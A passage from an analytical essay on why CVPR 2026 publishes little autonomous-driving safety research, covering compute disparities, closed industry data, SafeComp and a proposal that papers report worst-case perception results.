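An attendee's blog post, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), reports that papers using more graphics processors were more likely to be accepted, but gives no figure for the correlation. The post also describes the survey of computing resources as mandatory, whereas CVPR describes it as an invitation and adds that reviewers could not see the answers. If the correlation is real, groups that can run many experiments have an advantage, whether they are trying to raise benchmark scores or testing a detector under 27 corruptions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of a bias against safety.

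Closed industrial data are a better-documented obstacle. The blog post describes Sensor2Sensor, a Waymo model that turns ordinary dashcam video into eight camera views with matching lidar. Waymo trained it on about 100,000 10-second clips (278 hours of driving) and has not released it. *The Map of CVPR 2026* reports that about 19% of abstracts in the clusters on reinforcement learning, VLAs and agents link to code or a project page, compared with 33% in the cluster that includes 3D detection. These figures concern code, and driving data are probably harder to get. NHTSA had to send Tesla a formal request to learn at what distance its software detects an object in fog, and university researchers have no power to make such requests.

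This explains why outsiders publish few failure rates for real cars, but not the lack of papers on requirements. The stop-sign example and SMIRK show that such papers can be written without a manufacturer's data.

Many safety results also apply to only one vehicle. For example, the 80 metres in the stop-sign requirement suits only certain speeds and brakes. Reviewers may reasonably ask what other researchers would learn from such a result. There are no figures on how often they reject papers for this reason. Medical vision is a counterexample, because it was among the five areas with the most submissions even though its results can depend on one hospital's scanner and patients. Chen Change Loy, one of the programme chairs, told CVPR that he expects medical and other applied work to keep growing.

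Finally, safety researchers have their own conferences. The International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, SafeComp (2026), has existed since 1979 and met for the 45th time in Valencia in September 2026. Its eight workshops included the ninth on AI safety engineering and the 13th on assurance for critical systems. At least three independent reviewers also assess each full paper at these workshops. SafeComp is much older than deep learning, so it cannot have been founded because of the lack of safety work at CVPR. It is an obvious choice for an author with a safety argument to publish, because more of its readers will know what a safety case is.

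But we can't tell from SafeComp's existence whether authors prefer it or go there because CVPR rejected their papers. CVPR's organisers could find out from their records of how many papers each area received. Suppose authors submitted 300 papers on driving safety. If CVPR accepted about 76 of them, matching its overall rate of 25.4%, reviewers would not be the main problem, and the organisers would have to ask why so few people submit. If it accepted 30, they would have reason to look at the reviews.

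### Does a research conference have to do this?

A defender of CVPR could argue that the conference isn't responsible for any of this. Certifiers have to examine a particular product together with its brakes, maps and maintenance, and much of the evidence is confidential. Three volunteer reviewers with expertise in image generation or 3D reconstruction are not qualified to judge a safety case, and a manufacturer might wrongly cite their approval as evidence of safety in court or in advertising. On this view, CVPR should publish work on better detectors and monitors, SafeComp should cover how to argue about their safety, and authorities should decide whether to certify cars.

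This argument is convincing as a case against turning CVPR into a certification body, but less so as a reason to leave out information that safety engineers need when they choose a method. Manufacturers often start from published research, and a leaderboard that ranks detectors by average score can lead them to choose the wrong one, as the comparison of MambaFusion and RoboFusion showed. Researchers already have the results for each condition when they compute the average, so reporting the worst result would only add a line to a table.

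In 2026, CVPR invited authors to report the computing resources they used. It did not show these reports to reviewers, and it offered awards for efficiency and transparency. CVPR could use a similar form for perception papers to request the worst result in any tested condition, the longest run of frames in which the model missed the same person, and the processing time on a computer that fits in a car. It could also ask whether results for pedestrians got worse when the average improved, as they did for Rein on Cityscapes.
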